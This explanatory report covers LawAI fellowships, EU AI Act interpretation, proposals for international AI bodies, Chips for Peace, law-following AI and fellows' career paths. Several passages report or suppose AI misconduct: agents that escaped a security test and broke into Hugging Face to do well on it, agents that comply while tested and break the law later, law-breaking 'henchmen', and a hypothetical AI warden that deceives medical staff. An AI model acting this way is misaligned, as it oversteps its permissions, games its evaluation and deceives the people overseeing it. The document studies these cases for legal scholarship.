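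It's also unclear which calculations count. The Commission's guidelines include those used to generate artificial training data, and these can add a lot to the total. But the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, and a company just over the threshold would have good reason to ask for a narrower reading.

Another problem arises when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. In the example that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which hardly anyone would use for a modification. Someone could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* develops a different approach based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, which would presumably put more responsibility on whoever removed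 the safety training.

The hardest question is whether the Act covers the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, a company's own model can fall outside the rules if it serves purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A fellow could argue that the security test behind the break-in stopped being purely internal when the agents reached someone else's customers. But a court may hesitate to let the Act's coverage depend on whether something went wrong.

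The EU team's *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* sets out the arguments on questions like these. In LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Winter says that many of the Act's most important provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. Contributors therefore give the best case for each reading and say when they prefer one. This helps regulators anticipate what a company's lawyers will argue, and it trains fellows to make the best case for a reading they may think is wrong.

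Copyright raises similar problems for lawyers with a different background. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) connects the Act's duties with copyright law and recent cases. LawAI's EU team focuses on safety and enforcement instead, and has recently started working on Germany's national approach to AI.

### Should an AI agency inspect or do research?

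The usual argument for an international AI body is that an EU rule can't stop a company from training a dangerous model outside Europe if it never sells the model there. LPP offered its fellows international bodies as a research subject in 2023. Many proposals for such a body borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

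IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody has diverted any to weapons. An AI version could inspect data centres and check whether companies had tested their models as promised. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency that certifies countries' own regulation. Countries without a certificate would not be able to import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could train frontier models together.

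CERN exists because its members wanted machines that none of them could easily afford alone. An AI version of CERN would pool money, computers and researchers. It could study how to make AI safe, or go further and build frontier models itself, so that companies would have less reason to race.

Uranium is a poor analogy for AI because inspectors can weigh uranium and detect when some is missing, whereas a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Enriched uranium also has few uses, but the chips that train a dangerous model can equally well train a harmless one.

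The politics differ too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of all its members except the five nuclear powers it recognises. Those five include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier models are developed, so an AI agency on the same terms couldn't require inspections in the countries where they were most needed.

CERN is a difficult model for a shared AI laboratory because it publishes its results and does no military work. Particle physicists have little reason to hide a discovery, but an AI laboratory that published everything might give dangerous abilities to anyone who downloaded its models. A laboratory that kept secrets would need guards, and its members would have to agree on who could use the models. A shared laboratory limited to safety research looks much more realistic, since countries gain when their rivals' AI is safe, although some safety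 research would also make models more capable.

Matthijs Maas, a former fellow, published a book on international institutions for governing AI, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, with Oxford University Press in September 2025. That summer, LawAI listed international regulatory institutions as one of the two main subjects for Legal Frontiers fellows. For 2027 it has replaced that subject with automated governance, so a fellow who wants to design an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA would probably have to propose the project.

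### What is Chips for Peace?

LawAI's own proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), relies on the supply of computer chips. It takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. Countries that joined would promise to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with poorer members, and stop outsiders from getting high-risk models.

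Each promise is meant to make the others easier to accept. A country that accepts strict rules wants to know that its neighbour won't use lax rules to attract the same companies. A country with no AI industry has little reason to help enforce the rules unless it gets something in return, such as cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash.

The threat behind the agreement is that a country that broke the rules could lose access to the chip supply chain. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed over 90% of that chain's value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to produce them.

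O'Keefe proposes an organisation whose member countries would agree on standards and write them into their own laws, because countries are unlikely to accept a world regulator. Its experts would check compliance and members would evaluate one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy, as they already do.

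The proposal has several weak points, most of which O'Keefe names. Nobody knows how reliably inspectors could check what a chip has been used for. Governments may develop frontier AI themselves, and they are less likely to regulate their own armies than their companies. If China builds its own chip industry, exclusion will no longer be effective. Generous benefit-sharing is also risky because a member could take the chips and leave.

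Controls also have drawbacks for the countries that impose them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that excessive US export controls would shut US companies out of large markets and probably slow AI development. It preferred sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. This approach is compatible with Chips for Peace, but it treats access to chips mainly as a bargaining tool for one country.

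So far, governments have focused more on securing the supply of chips than on regulating their use. The US launched a partnership called Pax Silica in December 2025. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative*, officials presented it as a response to vulnerable supply chains, coercion and unfair trade. Those are reasons to protect chip factories, but not to regulate what people do with the chips. Still, if members later wanted safety rules, the partnership would be the obvious place to start because it already coordinates on chips.

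### Do states already have a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe?

A new treaty would take years, so the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) asked whether existing international law requires states to reduce existential risk. It contributed research to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which human rights experts adopted in 2023. LPP was excited about the principles because one document would then set out existing obligations, including duties to forecast disasters and to reduce the risk from unaligned AI (AI that doesn't do what people want).

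LPP hadn't published that research when it described it, but lawyers can build the argument from familiar rules. Human rights treaties oblige states to protect life, and the UN's Human Rights Committee applies this to foreseeable threats from private companies as well as from officials. Under customary law, a state must also take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't do serious harm to other countries. If an AI company might foreseeably cause a catastrophe, its home state should therefore at least find out how large the danger is and regulate accordingly.

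The International Court of Justice strengthened this argument in July 2025, when it advised that states have such a duty of care over greenhouse gas emissions. If the duty covers harm that builds up over decades from millions of sources, it's hard to see why it would exclude harm from a handful of AI laboratories.

But courts have far better evidence on climate change than anyone has on AI catastrophe. A government could say that experts disagree and that it has taken reasonable care by setting up a testing institute. A court might well accept that answer, because the duty concerns effort rather than results.

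Enforcement is weaker still. Experts wrote the Maastricht Principles, which don't bind any state. China has never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and American courts don't apply it directly. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both countries have accepted its authority. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the argument is most useful beforehand, to a diplomat or a domestic court looking for a reason to act, but it's unlikely to force an unwilling government to do anything.

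Maas has since explored a way to make treaties harder to break. In December 2025, Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi published an article on treaty-following AI, which LawAI describes as AI agents that could help states commit to treaties and carry them out. For example, if a country's military AI agents refused to violate an arms agreement, a general's order to cheat would fail. Other countries would still have to check that the country was actually using these agents and that nobody had altered them, so the inspection problem would remain.

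### What must a law-following agent refuse?

Treaty-following AI extends the idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. The paper argues that developers should build some AI agents to obey the law, and that the law should require this.

Fellows start from the fact that companies want to build agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. People use computers to commit fraud, extortion and theft, so these agents will be able to do the same. A developer has to decide what an agent does when crime would help its user.

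An AI agent could be what the article calls an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for the user, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. A law-following agent refuses to break the law even if the user would profit and nobody would find out. Like a good employee, it is still loyal, but only within the law.

A law-abiding agent must refuse illegal orders and must also avoid illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. Suppose a user asks it to get a refund for a broken washing machine. The agent may write to the shop, quote consumer law and threaten to sue, but it may not decide to forge a receipt, even if the result might please the user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had this second problem, since they were trying to do well on a test.

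The market may not produce law-abiding AI on its own, because O'Keefe and co-authors expect healthy demand for AI "henchmen", agents that would break the law for their owners. Such an agent wouldn't testify against its owner in return for a shorter sentence, and the owner might be able to erase its memory. Many honest people might also not mind if their agent broke minor rules for them.

Liability would discourage some of this, but the authors would also place legal duties on the agent itself. Legal duties usually fall only on people and organisations that also have rights. The authors propose a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but no rights. They compare it to a knife that could tell it was about to be used for murder and pull back its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require this of such a knife without deciding whether it is a person.

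More than forty scholars discussed the category at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some participants feared that blaming the agent would draw attention away from its developer. Others thought that an agent would need some rights, such as the right to a lawyer or an appeal, for anyone to judge fairly whether it broke the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept the second point, though they expect that agents would need far fewer rights than people. Two of the 2025 fellows, Julius Hattingh and Henry Thompson, helped write the report.

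### Why law, and why government first?

Companies already give their models values, and people who don't share those values object. The case for law is that elected legislatures made it, everyone knows where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Ethics has no similar process. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the idea on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI that did what people wanted would follow any obviously good law anyway. That is true if everyone wants the same thing, but not when a user wants to rob someone.

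The idea matters most in government because the usual restraints on officials don't work on machines. A prison warden who illegally denies a prisoner medicine can be jailed or sued. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical AI warden that does the same by deceiving the medical staff, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can't sue the AI because the relevant federal statute applies only to a "person". They also can't sue the staff, who didn't know, or the state, which is immune.

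Officials can also refuse illegal orders. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them won't. If AI henchmen replaced them, that protection would disappear. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that governments should verify that an AI agent obeys the law before giving it public power. The longer article suggests requiring agents to pass a test before deployment. Congress could also declare that official acts by untested agents have no legal effect.

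Thompson's economic model of rogue agents suggests that budgets and sanctions can partly replace good design, which affects where such tests are worth running. That may work for a private company's agents, because the state can fine the company or cut off the agent's money. It works much less well for the state's own agents, because the state would have to punish itself.

### What if the law is vague, unjust or contradictory?

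Much of the law is vague. An AI agent preparing a tax return may find a deduction that a court would probably allow. An agent that refused every doubtful deduction would be a worse accountant than a human. O'Keefe and co-authors would therefore let agents take some legal risk. The amount should surely depend on the stakes, since a 20% chance of being wrong about the law is tolerable for a tax deduction but not for a drone strike.

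An agent could judge that risk by predicting what a court would decide. It would have to ignore improper reasons it might win, such as evidence it could hide or a judge who takes bribes. Prediction doesn't work for rules that never reach a court, including many that bind presidents and spies. The agent would have to interpret those rules on its own, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

Standards such as reasonable care may be less of an obstacle to designing law-abiding AI than they seem. One study discussed at the Cambridge workshop found that language models, like human jurors, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost. This is encouraging if the aim is to match juries, but less so for legal scholars, most of whom think cost should matter more.

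International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines what counts as excessive. A weapon that is too permissive kills civilians, while too much caution may leave soldiers undefended. O'Keefe and colleagues note that this body of law mostly regulates how armies use weapons rather than how engineers design them. They think design rules fit best where commanders can't supervise an AI agent closely enough to keep its use lawful.

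Unjust laws are a more serious problem, because in a dictatorship an agent that followed the law might refuse to help a dissident print leaflets. The article acknowledges this and leaves it unsolved. Requiring the agent to follow only core laws doesn't solve it, because a dictator can put sedition in the criminal code. It would help to require agents only to refuse illegal acts, and to bar them from reporting users without a court order. The dissident could then still print the leaflets without the agent's help.

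Democracies have unjust laws too, and some changed because people broke them. An agent that refused to help anyone break segregation laws in 1955 would have acted wrongly. The authors accept that legal systems need some disobedience, and they don't claim that law should be an agent's only constraint. An agent could have ethical reasons to refuse something legal. Whether it should ever break the law for ethical reasons is a much harder question, because that would return the decision to the company that chose its ethics.

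Laws can also conflict. If an American court orders a company to hand over emails stored in Germany and EU privacy law forbids the transfer, the company's AI agent can't obey both. A human lawyer would negotiate, ask the court to narrow the order, or advise the client which penalty to risk. An agent should probably stop and ask a person. A rule against doing anything illegal anywhere would be worse, because agents everywhere would then have to follow the strictest country's laws, such as limits on what can be written about its king.

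All of this assumes that developers can make an agent law-abiding. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal part of the proposal easier than the technical part. An agent might follow the law during testing and break it afterwards. The summer's events make that risk hard to dismiss, and a licence based on such a test could give officials false confidence. For now, a government would need to keep monitoring its agents after they passed the test.

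### Automated governance

The newest subject for Legal Frontiers fellows is what happens to the rule of law when AI does much of a government's work. LawAI made it one of the track's two priorities for 2027. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow rather than a summer fellow, had already addressed the subject in a November 2025 lecture on what he calls the Unitary Artificial Executive. Presidents have never been able to control every official, because there are too many of them and they use their own judgment. Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove that limit and concentrate power in the president to an unprecedented degree.

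AI agents designed to follow the law need someone to tell them what the law is. The president and the Justice Department can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents accepted those interpretations, a president could get them to treat almost anything as legal by having a lawyer write a memo. If they refused, a company's software would be overruling an elected president on the meaning of the law. Congress could require agents to follow the courts instead, but it isn't clear that the Constitution allows this.

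Courts would gain power as well. Today, a judge's mistaken ruling spreads slowly, and officials elsewhere may ignore it until a higher court decides. If every government AI agent updated its behaviour overnight, one district judge could change how the whole government acted. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such cases to panels of three judges chosen at random from around the country.

Perfect obedience to the law could also cause problems. Legislators write some rules assuming that nobody will enforce them fully, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Participants in the Cambridge workshop considered what would happen if software monitored the whole internet for breaches of EU privacy law. Rules that authorities now seldom enforce would suddenly matter, possibly in ways that Parliament never intended.

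A government that avoided these problems by not using AI agents would give up faster and cheaper services, and it might lack the means to supervise the agents that companies use. LawAI has published several pieces on the middle ground, including a May 2026 commentary, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The title borrows the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's power to approve or reject senior officials. The comparison is promising because an AI system that runs a benefits programme may affect more people than most of the officials the Senate votes on. But the Senate already takes months over many nominees, and an agency may want to replace its AI system several times a year.

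## Which jobs have former fellows taken, and how much did the fellowship matter?

LawAI tells applicants that former summer fellows have gone on to law and policy roles at the US Department of Commerce, the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), leading AI companies, universities and think tanks. It gives no names or numbers, so the claim would be true even if only one fellow had worked at each place and had since left.

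LawAI leaves the two European bodies out of the list on its US track page. Both appear in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Winter Research Fellowship (EU Law)*, a copy of LawAI's 2025 notice for the EU track. The difference may reflect where each track's fellows went. LawAI goes further in its general description of itself, saying that alumni have reached "senior roles" in these kinds of institution.

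### Where seven of 33 fellows went

The 2020 and 2021 rounds are the easiest to check because the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) reported how many fellows it took, 21 in all. Four of them have a later job on public record. LPP reported other news about five more. For example, Lisa Forsberg became an LPP research affiliate, and Piotr Bystranowski kept working with LPP's researchers on experiments about which laws would best reduce catastrophic risk. LPP did not report what the other twelve did next.

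Twelve more fellows from later rounds have short profiles online, and three of them have since joined LawAI's staff. So seven of these 33 people have a known later job.

| Fellow | Round | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | 2020 | Coordinator of ILINA in Kenya |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | 2020 or 2021 | US Department of Commerce, then the Carnegie Endowment |
| Matthijs Maas | 2021 | LPP |
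| José Villalobos | 2021 | LPP, then the Future of Life Institute |
| Hannes Bastians | Later | LawAI |
| Maarten Herbosch | Later | LawAI |
| Alexandra Jumper | Later | LawAI |

Five of the seven went to work for LPP or LawAI. That share is probably higher than it is among all fellows, since an organisation knows most about the people it hires. None of the seven joined the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or an AI company. Other fellows may well have done so, but for now LawAI's own statement is the only evidence for that part of the claim.

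The part about the Commerce Department is accurate. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* and Just Security's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*, he was a senior policy adviser to Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, from 2023 to 2025. He worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. He is now a fellow at Carnegie, a think tank in Washington.

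The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) listed him among the 2020 fellows in its overview of its programmes, but dated his fellowship to 2021 in its annual report for 2022. The overview is more likely to be right, because LPP sorted the fellows by year there and mentioned the date only in passing in the report. His project was about how American democracy could represent the interests of future generations. It led to the paper on how agencies should analyse catastrophic risk that won LPP's writing competition, but the project had little to do with semiconductors.

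The connection is closer for José Villalobos. He began his fellowship by studying why groups make poor decisions about existential risk, then turned to impact litigation and continued that project on LPP's staff, according to LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos*. He later moved directly from LPP to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. He is its Multilateral Governance Lead and works mostly on building a new international system for governing AI, according to the institute's *José Jaime Villalobos*. He already had a PhD in international law before the fellowship, but the fellowship led directly to his first job at LPP.

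LPP also took credit for the careers of some people who may never have been fellows. Its 2022 report listed "former team members and program participants" together. Among them, Jonas Schuett and Leonie Koessler had gone to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Renan Araújo to Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. Schuett had been on LPP's staff. A year or two working at LPP should affect someone's career more than a summer there, so these cases are weak evidence of what fellowships do. LPP did acknowledge that some of these people had first encountered its ideas elsewhere.

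It is too early to know what jobs some of the 26 will take. When their profiles were written, William Dinneen, Umang Bansal and Nicolas McMullan were still studying for their JDs, and Thomas Dorsey was working on a JD and a PhD. The student from Chicago who spends the summer of 2027 at LawAI will graduate in 2028, take the bar exam that July and get a licence a few months later. A two-year clerkship would delay their first permanent job until 2030.

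### Government jobs

A lawyer can work on AI for the US government as an attorney or a policy adviser. An attorney at the Commerce Department might draft a rule on which chips companies need a licence to export. The attorney would check that Congress gave the department the power to make the rule, define the chips so that a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by changing one specification, answer companies' objections and help defend the rule in court. A policy adviser works on what the rule should achieve, collects other departments' views and briefs the secretary.

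Federal attorneys need a law degree and a licence from at least one state, and agencies normally hire only US citizens for these posts. Work on classified material also requires a security clearance, which can take months. Policy advisers don't need a law licence, but a cabinet secretary's closest advisers are often political appointees, who leave when the administration changes. Phillips-Robins's time at Commerce ended in 2025, the year Trump returned to office.

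Lawyers at the EU AI Office write guidelines on the AI Act and draft requests for information from companies. Since August 2026, they can also prepare fines. A company may challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, so lawyers must be able to justify each step that led to it. The European Commission's contract staff must normally be EU citizens and know two EU languages.

The UK AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, relies largely on agreements with companies to test their models before release. A lawyer there might therefore negotiate what the testers may see and whom they may tell. The British civil service is open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some others, if they have the right to work in the UK. Sensitive posts also require security vetting, which is harder for people who have recently moved to the country.

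A fellowship can help with all these jobs. A fellow leaves with a piece of writing on a relevant question, a referee who knows the subject and a better idea of what officials need. Someone who has spent ten weeks studying agencies' powers over frontier models will do better in an interview at the Commerce Department than someone who has only read about those powers in the news.

But LawAI recruits more widely than governments do, so some fellows' nationality limits their access to government jobs. A Brazilian lawyer who has studied EU law could join LawAI's EU track but would normally be ineligible for the AI Office afterwards. An Indian citizen with an American JD could be a fellow in Washington but would have great difficulty becoming a federal attorney. For these fellows, think tanks and companies are more realistic employers.

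### Jobs at AI companies

Suppose a company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another firm's computers. The company's lawyers must quickly decide whether state law requires the company to report the incident, and how soon. They check whether it must also tell the EU AI Office. They make sure nobody deletes records a court may want, and they review public statements, because a misleading one could be grounds for a lawsuit.

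Between emergencies, these lawyers review new products, negotiate contracts and help write the safety frameworks that state laws require. Companies generally want them to be licensed and to have several years' experience at a law firm or another company. Companies also employ people, many of them lawyers, to comment on bills and talk to officials. These policy jobs don't usually require a licence.

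For legal jobs at frontier AI companies, a fellowship is most useful to someone who already has the required experience. LawAI's *Aaron Schapiro* describes a US fellow who had been a partner at a large international law firm and general counsel (the chief lawyer) at three technology companies that use AI. A frontier AI company might hire someone with this background without a fellowship, but ten weeks of research on catastrophic risk would show that he understood what was unusual about its work.

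A student can't get that kind of experience in a summer at LawAI. The student from Chicago might do better to spend a few years at a law firm that advises AI companies, even if the work is less interesting. A company lawyer also owes loyalty and confidentiality to the company, which raises conflicts of interest that a think tank researcher doesn't face in the same form.

### Jobs at think tanks

Think tank work is the closest match to the fellowship and nearly the same. Jobright's *(Senior) Research Fellow jobs in United States* reproduces LawAI's notice for long-term research staff, who write academic papers, policy reports and submissions to governments, alone or with colleagues. LawAI's one-year EU law posts combine research with consulting for people involved in European AI regulation, according to New Law Journal's *(Senior) research scholar* (2026).

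These researchers rarely need a law licence because they don't represent clients in court, but they do need to show that they can find a good question and answer it clearly without much help. A fellow can show this in ten weeks, and the think tank learns more from watching someone work than it could from an interview.

Hannes Bastians went from fellow to Research Scholar at LawAI. According to LawAI's *Hannes Bastians*, he already had a German law degree, a Cambridge LLM and a doctorate, and had been a visiting researcher at Harvard. His doctorate was on how EU consumer law applies to non-fungible tokens, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership. He now works on general-purpose AI models. That looks like a real change of subject, although he might have made it without LawAI.

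The main drawbacks are pay and job security. A Research Scholar's pay starts at less than half what a large American firm pays a new lawyer, and the post ends after a year. LawAI says the programme is meant to support people's careers, so it expects most scholars to move on.

### Did the fellowship change anyone's career?

Many fellows had strong careers before they arrived. Jennifer Lee worked at the Commerce Department under Raimondo before her fellowship, so LawAI played no part in her getting that job. LawAI's profiles of three other fellows describe their backgrounds. Gregor Gindlin, an EU fellow, had trained at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and Federal Ministry of Justice. Abby Lemert had clerked for a federal appeals judge and worked on lawsuits over price-fixing by algorithm, and she was a fellow at Yale Law School. Ludivine Stewart, another EU fellow, was completing a PhD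 on the use of AI in asylum decisions.

LawAI chooses people like this because they are likely to do well, so if they later get good jobs in AI law, that may show only that LawAI is good at choosing. The same is true of Phillips-Robins, who clerked on a federal appeals court before joining Commerce. Such clerkships are among the most competitive jobs for young American lawyers, and they help former clerks get hired throughout the government.

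The six fellows of 2020 rated their enjoyment of the programme 6.8 out of 7 on average. Asked whether they would recommend it to an interested peer, they gave an average score of 7, the maximum.

In 2021, LPP instead asked fellows whether they were glad they had taken part, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. That is also high, but in a group of fifteen, the same average could come from seven 4s and eight 5s or from thirteen 5s and two 1s. Because LPP changed both the question and the scale, the scores don't show whether the second round was worse than the first.

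LPP collected the answers anonymously, which gave fellows some freedom to criticise, and right after the programme, before most of them could have changed jobs. One fellow wrote that they had felt bound to the field of their PhD and now saw other exciting career paths. Another was thinking of designing a university course. These were plans, and people often don't carry out the plans they make at the end of an enjoyable summer.

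LPP did a longer-term follow-up for its one-week Summer Institute of 2022, a different programme for less experienced people. Four months after the event, it asked the 35 participants what positive outcomes they could trace to it, and it published seven of the answers. One person had started a fellowship at LPP, and another had found work as a research assistant to a barrister and professor. A third had turned down a corporate law firm and was still looking for a policy job. The person with the most modest outcome had met a handful of possible collaborators and learned about some new work.

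Turning down a law firm is a serious decision, so the answer is good evidence that the week mattered to that person. But the seven answers come from at most a fifth of the participants, and LPP selected them without saying how many people replied. It also asked only for positive outcomes, so someone who regretted giving up a job had no obvious place to say so. LPP later admitted it had lacked the staff to follow up with participants properly.

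The Institute's admissions also show how strongly selection can affect such results. LPP said that 402 of the 473 applicants and 14 of the 35 participants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. So about 3% of the newcomers got in, compared with 30% of the other applicants (21 of 71). Most participants had therefore already taken an interest in the subject, and some of them would have looked for work in it anyway.

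Eight months after a June 2022 academic conference on longtermism and law, one participant told LPP that it had not fundamentally changed their research, because their PhD was nearly finished, but that it had given them ideas for the introduction and some chapters. Many fellowships probably have about as much effect.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The best way to measure the fellowship's effect would be to compare fellows' later careers with those of applicants LawAI nearly accepted. These applicants resemble the fellows in ability and interest, so any later differences are more likely to come from the fellowship.

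Suppose LawAI looks up 20 fellows and 20 narrowly rejected applicants three years later. It finds that 12 of the fellows (60%) work in AI law, compared with 8 of the rejected applicants (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

With groups this small, though, luck could easily explain it. The usual margin of error for a gap between two groups is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in AI law jobs and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The number 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true gap about 95% of the time. Here the margin is

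1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) ≈ 0.30

or 30 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from a 10-point loss to a 50-point gain. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 14 points, and the range runs from 6 to 34. LawAI could then be fairly confident that the fellows really did do better, but still not by how much.

LawAI could get a more reliable comparison by combining several years of fellows, though this would be slower. Adding more rejected applicants would help less, even though LawAI has thousands of them. Comparing 20 fellows with 200 rejected applicants would reduce the margin of error only to about 23 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of fellows. It would also include people who were never close to getting a place, which would make the fellowship look better than it is.

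Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants is still imperfect, since LawAI presumably had some reason for preferring the fellows. LawAI could avoid this problem by holding a lottery for the last few places. If 20 applicants seemed equally good and only ten places were left, it could draw names and then track the careers of all 20. Applicants might dislike being chosen by chance, but a lottery is no less fair than guessing if the interviewers can't tell which applicants are better.

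People who have left the field may also ignore a survey. In the example, suppose that seven of the eight rejected applicants with AI law jobs reply, but only three of the other twelve do. LawAI would find that seven of the ten who replied worked in AI law, and might conclude that the fellowship had done harm. Looking up everyone's job on professional websites would be better than relying on replies.

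LawAI would also have to decide how to count jobs at LawAI itself. If four of the twelve successful fellows worked there, eight would have AI law jobs elsewhere, the same number as in the rejected group. The whole gap would come from LawAI hiring people it had trained. Those hires might still be valuable if the four did good work, but other employers and future applicants would learn much less from the comparison.

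The gap could also exaggerate how many people the fellowship adds to the field. If a fellow gets the only legal post at an agency and a rejected applicant would otherwise have got it, the fellow's group gains one job and the other group loses one, but the agency still has one lawyer. The fellowship has helped the fellow, and perhaps the agency if the fellow is better trained, but it hasn't added anyone to the field.

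Other programmes could bias the result in the opposite direction, because someone LawAI turns down may join the Center for AI Safety or ILINA instead and learn much the same things. The comparison would then measure how much better LawAI is than the alternatives, and a small gap could mean that several fellowships work equally well.

### The shortage of senior researchers

LPP's trouble in hiring is the best evidence that fellowships meet a need. In early 2022, it advertised one visiting and three permanent posts for senior researchers. The 79 applicants included 38 professors of various ranks (counting British and Australian lecturers) and 19 postdoctoral researchers. LPP made one offer, to Maas, a former LPP fellow. Another 59 researchers told LPP that year they were interested in working there, and it hired none of them.

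LPP thought many of the applicants were highly qualified, but most were new to its priorities, and it wanted senior people who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. A fellowship is a natural solution because it gives an experienced lawyer a summer to learn the subject and lets LPP see whether the person is suited to it.

Maas's case is a weak test of that solution, however, because he had written his doctoral thesis on AI governance and hadn't needed a fellowship to become interested. LPP had also set an unusual requirement. An employer looking for an expert in administrative law or insurance might have found several good candidates among the 38 professors and taught them about AI after hiring them. LawAI now does something closer to this with its Research Scholars, who may be new to AI.

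A summer fellowship also can't produce a senior researcher quickly. A student who was a fellow in 2020 or 2021 may only now have enough experience to lead a project. New fellows need supervision, so the shortage of senior staff limits how many LawAI can take. For 2023, LPP planned to accept five to ten fellows, down from fifteen in 2021, so that its staff could work more closely with each one.

Hiring former fellows eases that limit, because they can supervise new fellows. LawAI tells applicants that a fellowship can be a "stepping stone" to a full-time job there. But former fellows who stay aren't available to the government agencies and companies that also need lawyers who understand AI.

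## How does a fellowship lead to a law professorship?

American law schools hire new professors mainly for their scholarship. A candidate needs at least one finished article and usually spends a year or two in a temporary post writing it. LawAI created its Academic Fellowship as such a post, and the University of Alabama offers another. A seasonal fellowship is too short to replace these posts, but a future professor can use it to draft an article.

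### From the August form to the job talk

Hiring starts more than a year before the job does. Candidates fill in a form for the Association of American Law Schools (AALS), which sends the forms to law schools in batches as the Faculty Appointments Register. Stanford Law School's *Get Hired*, a guide for its graduates, gives early August as the usual deadline for the first batch. Missing that batch is a serious handicap, because many committees choose whom to interview before the next one arrives. *Get Hired* also recommends writing directly to 20 to 40 schools.

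The form has little space, so candidates attach a CV and a research agenda. The agenda describes what they have written, what they will write next and how the projects fit together. Someone working on AI might start with an article on who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, then plan one on insurance and another on how courts should treat evidence about a model's training. Stanford considers the agenda the hardest part of the application for most people. The committee reads it to judge whether the candidate will keep producing ideas after the first article.

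Committees next interview candidates for about half an hour, traditionally at a conference in Washington but now often by video. Schools then invite the candidates they like to campus, mostly between November and February, to meet the faculty and give a job talk. According to Columbia Law School's *Do I want to be a law professor?*, the candidate usually presents a paper for 15 to 30 minutes and answers questions for another 40 to 60. Many of the professors listening work in other fields, so a candidate who studies AI agents has to explain quickly why a specialist in contracts should care. According to Stanford, schools have rejected candidates largely because their talks ignored a faculty member's work.

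The whole faculty votes on whether to make an offer. Some schools require an answer before the candidate has heard from the others, so the candidate may have to accept a second choice or turn it down without knowing whether a better offer will come. These stages were still standard in July 2026, when SEALS, an association of law schools, covered them in a workshop for aspiring professors.

Law schools have good reason to be careful when they hire a beginner, because they may be choosing a colleague for life. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Changing Entry-Level Market for Law Prof Jobs* pointed out that tenure is easy to get at most of them. A year or two in a temporary post gives the hiring committee more writing, more recommendations and usually some teaching to judge.

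Faculties care far more about scholarly potential than about anything else on a CV, according to advice on Turtle Talk (2026), a legal blog. Columbia says they increasingly want achievement as well. But the candidate's own law school still matters a great deal. Leiter Reports' *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026) notes that graduates of Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, NYU and Columbia make up as much as half of new hires in many years. More than 80% of Chicago's candidates found jobs in the latest round, while NYU places a quarter of its candidates or fewer in most years.

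### How many candidates get jobs?

Sarah Lawsky, a law professor at the University of Illinois, compiles the standard data on new hires. *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports 105 tenure-track hires at 75 schools, and *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report* (University of Illinois College of Law) later raised the total to 108. That is below the average of 122 a year between 2022 and 2025, but well above the average of 76 between 2014 and 2021.

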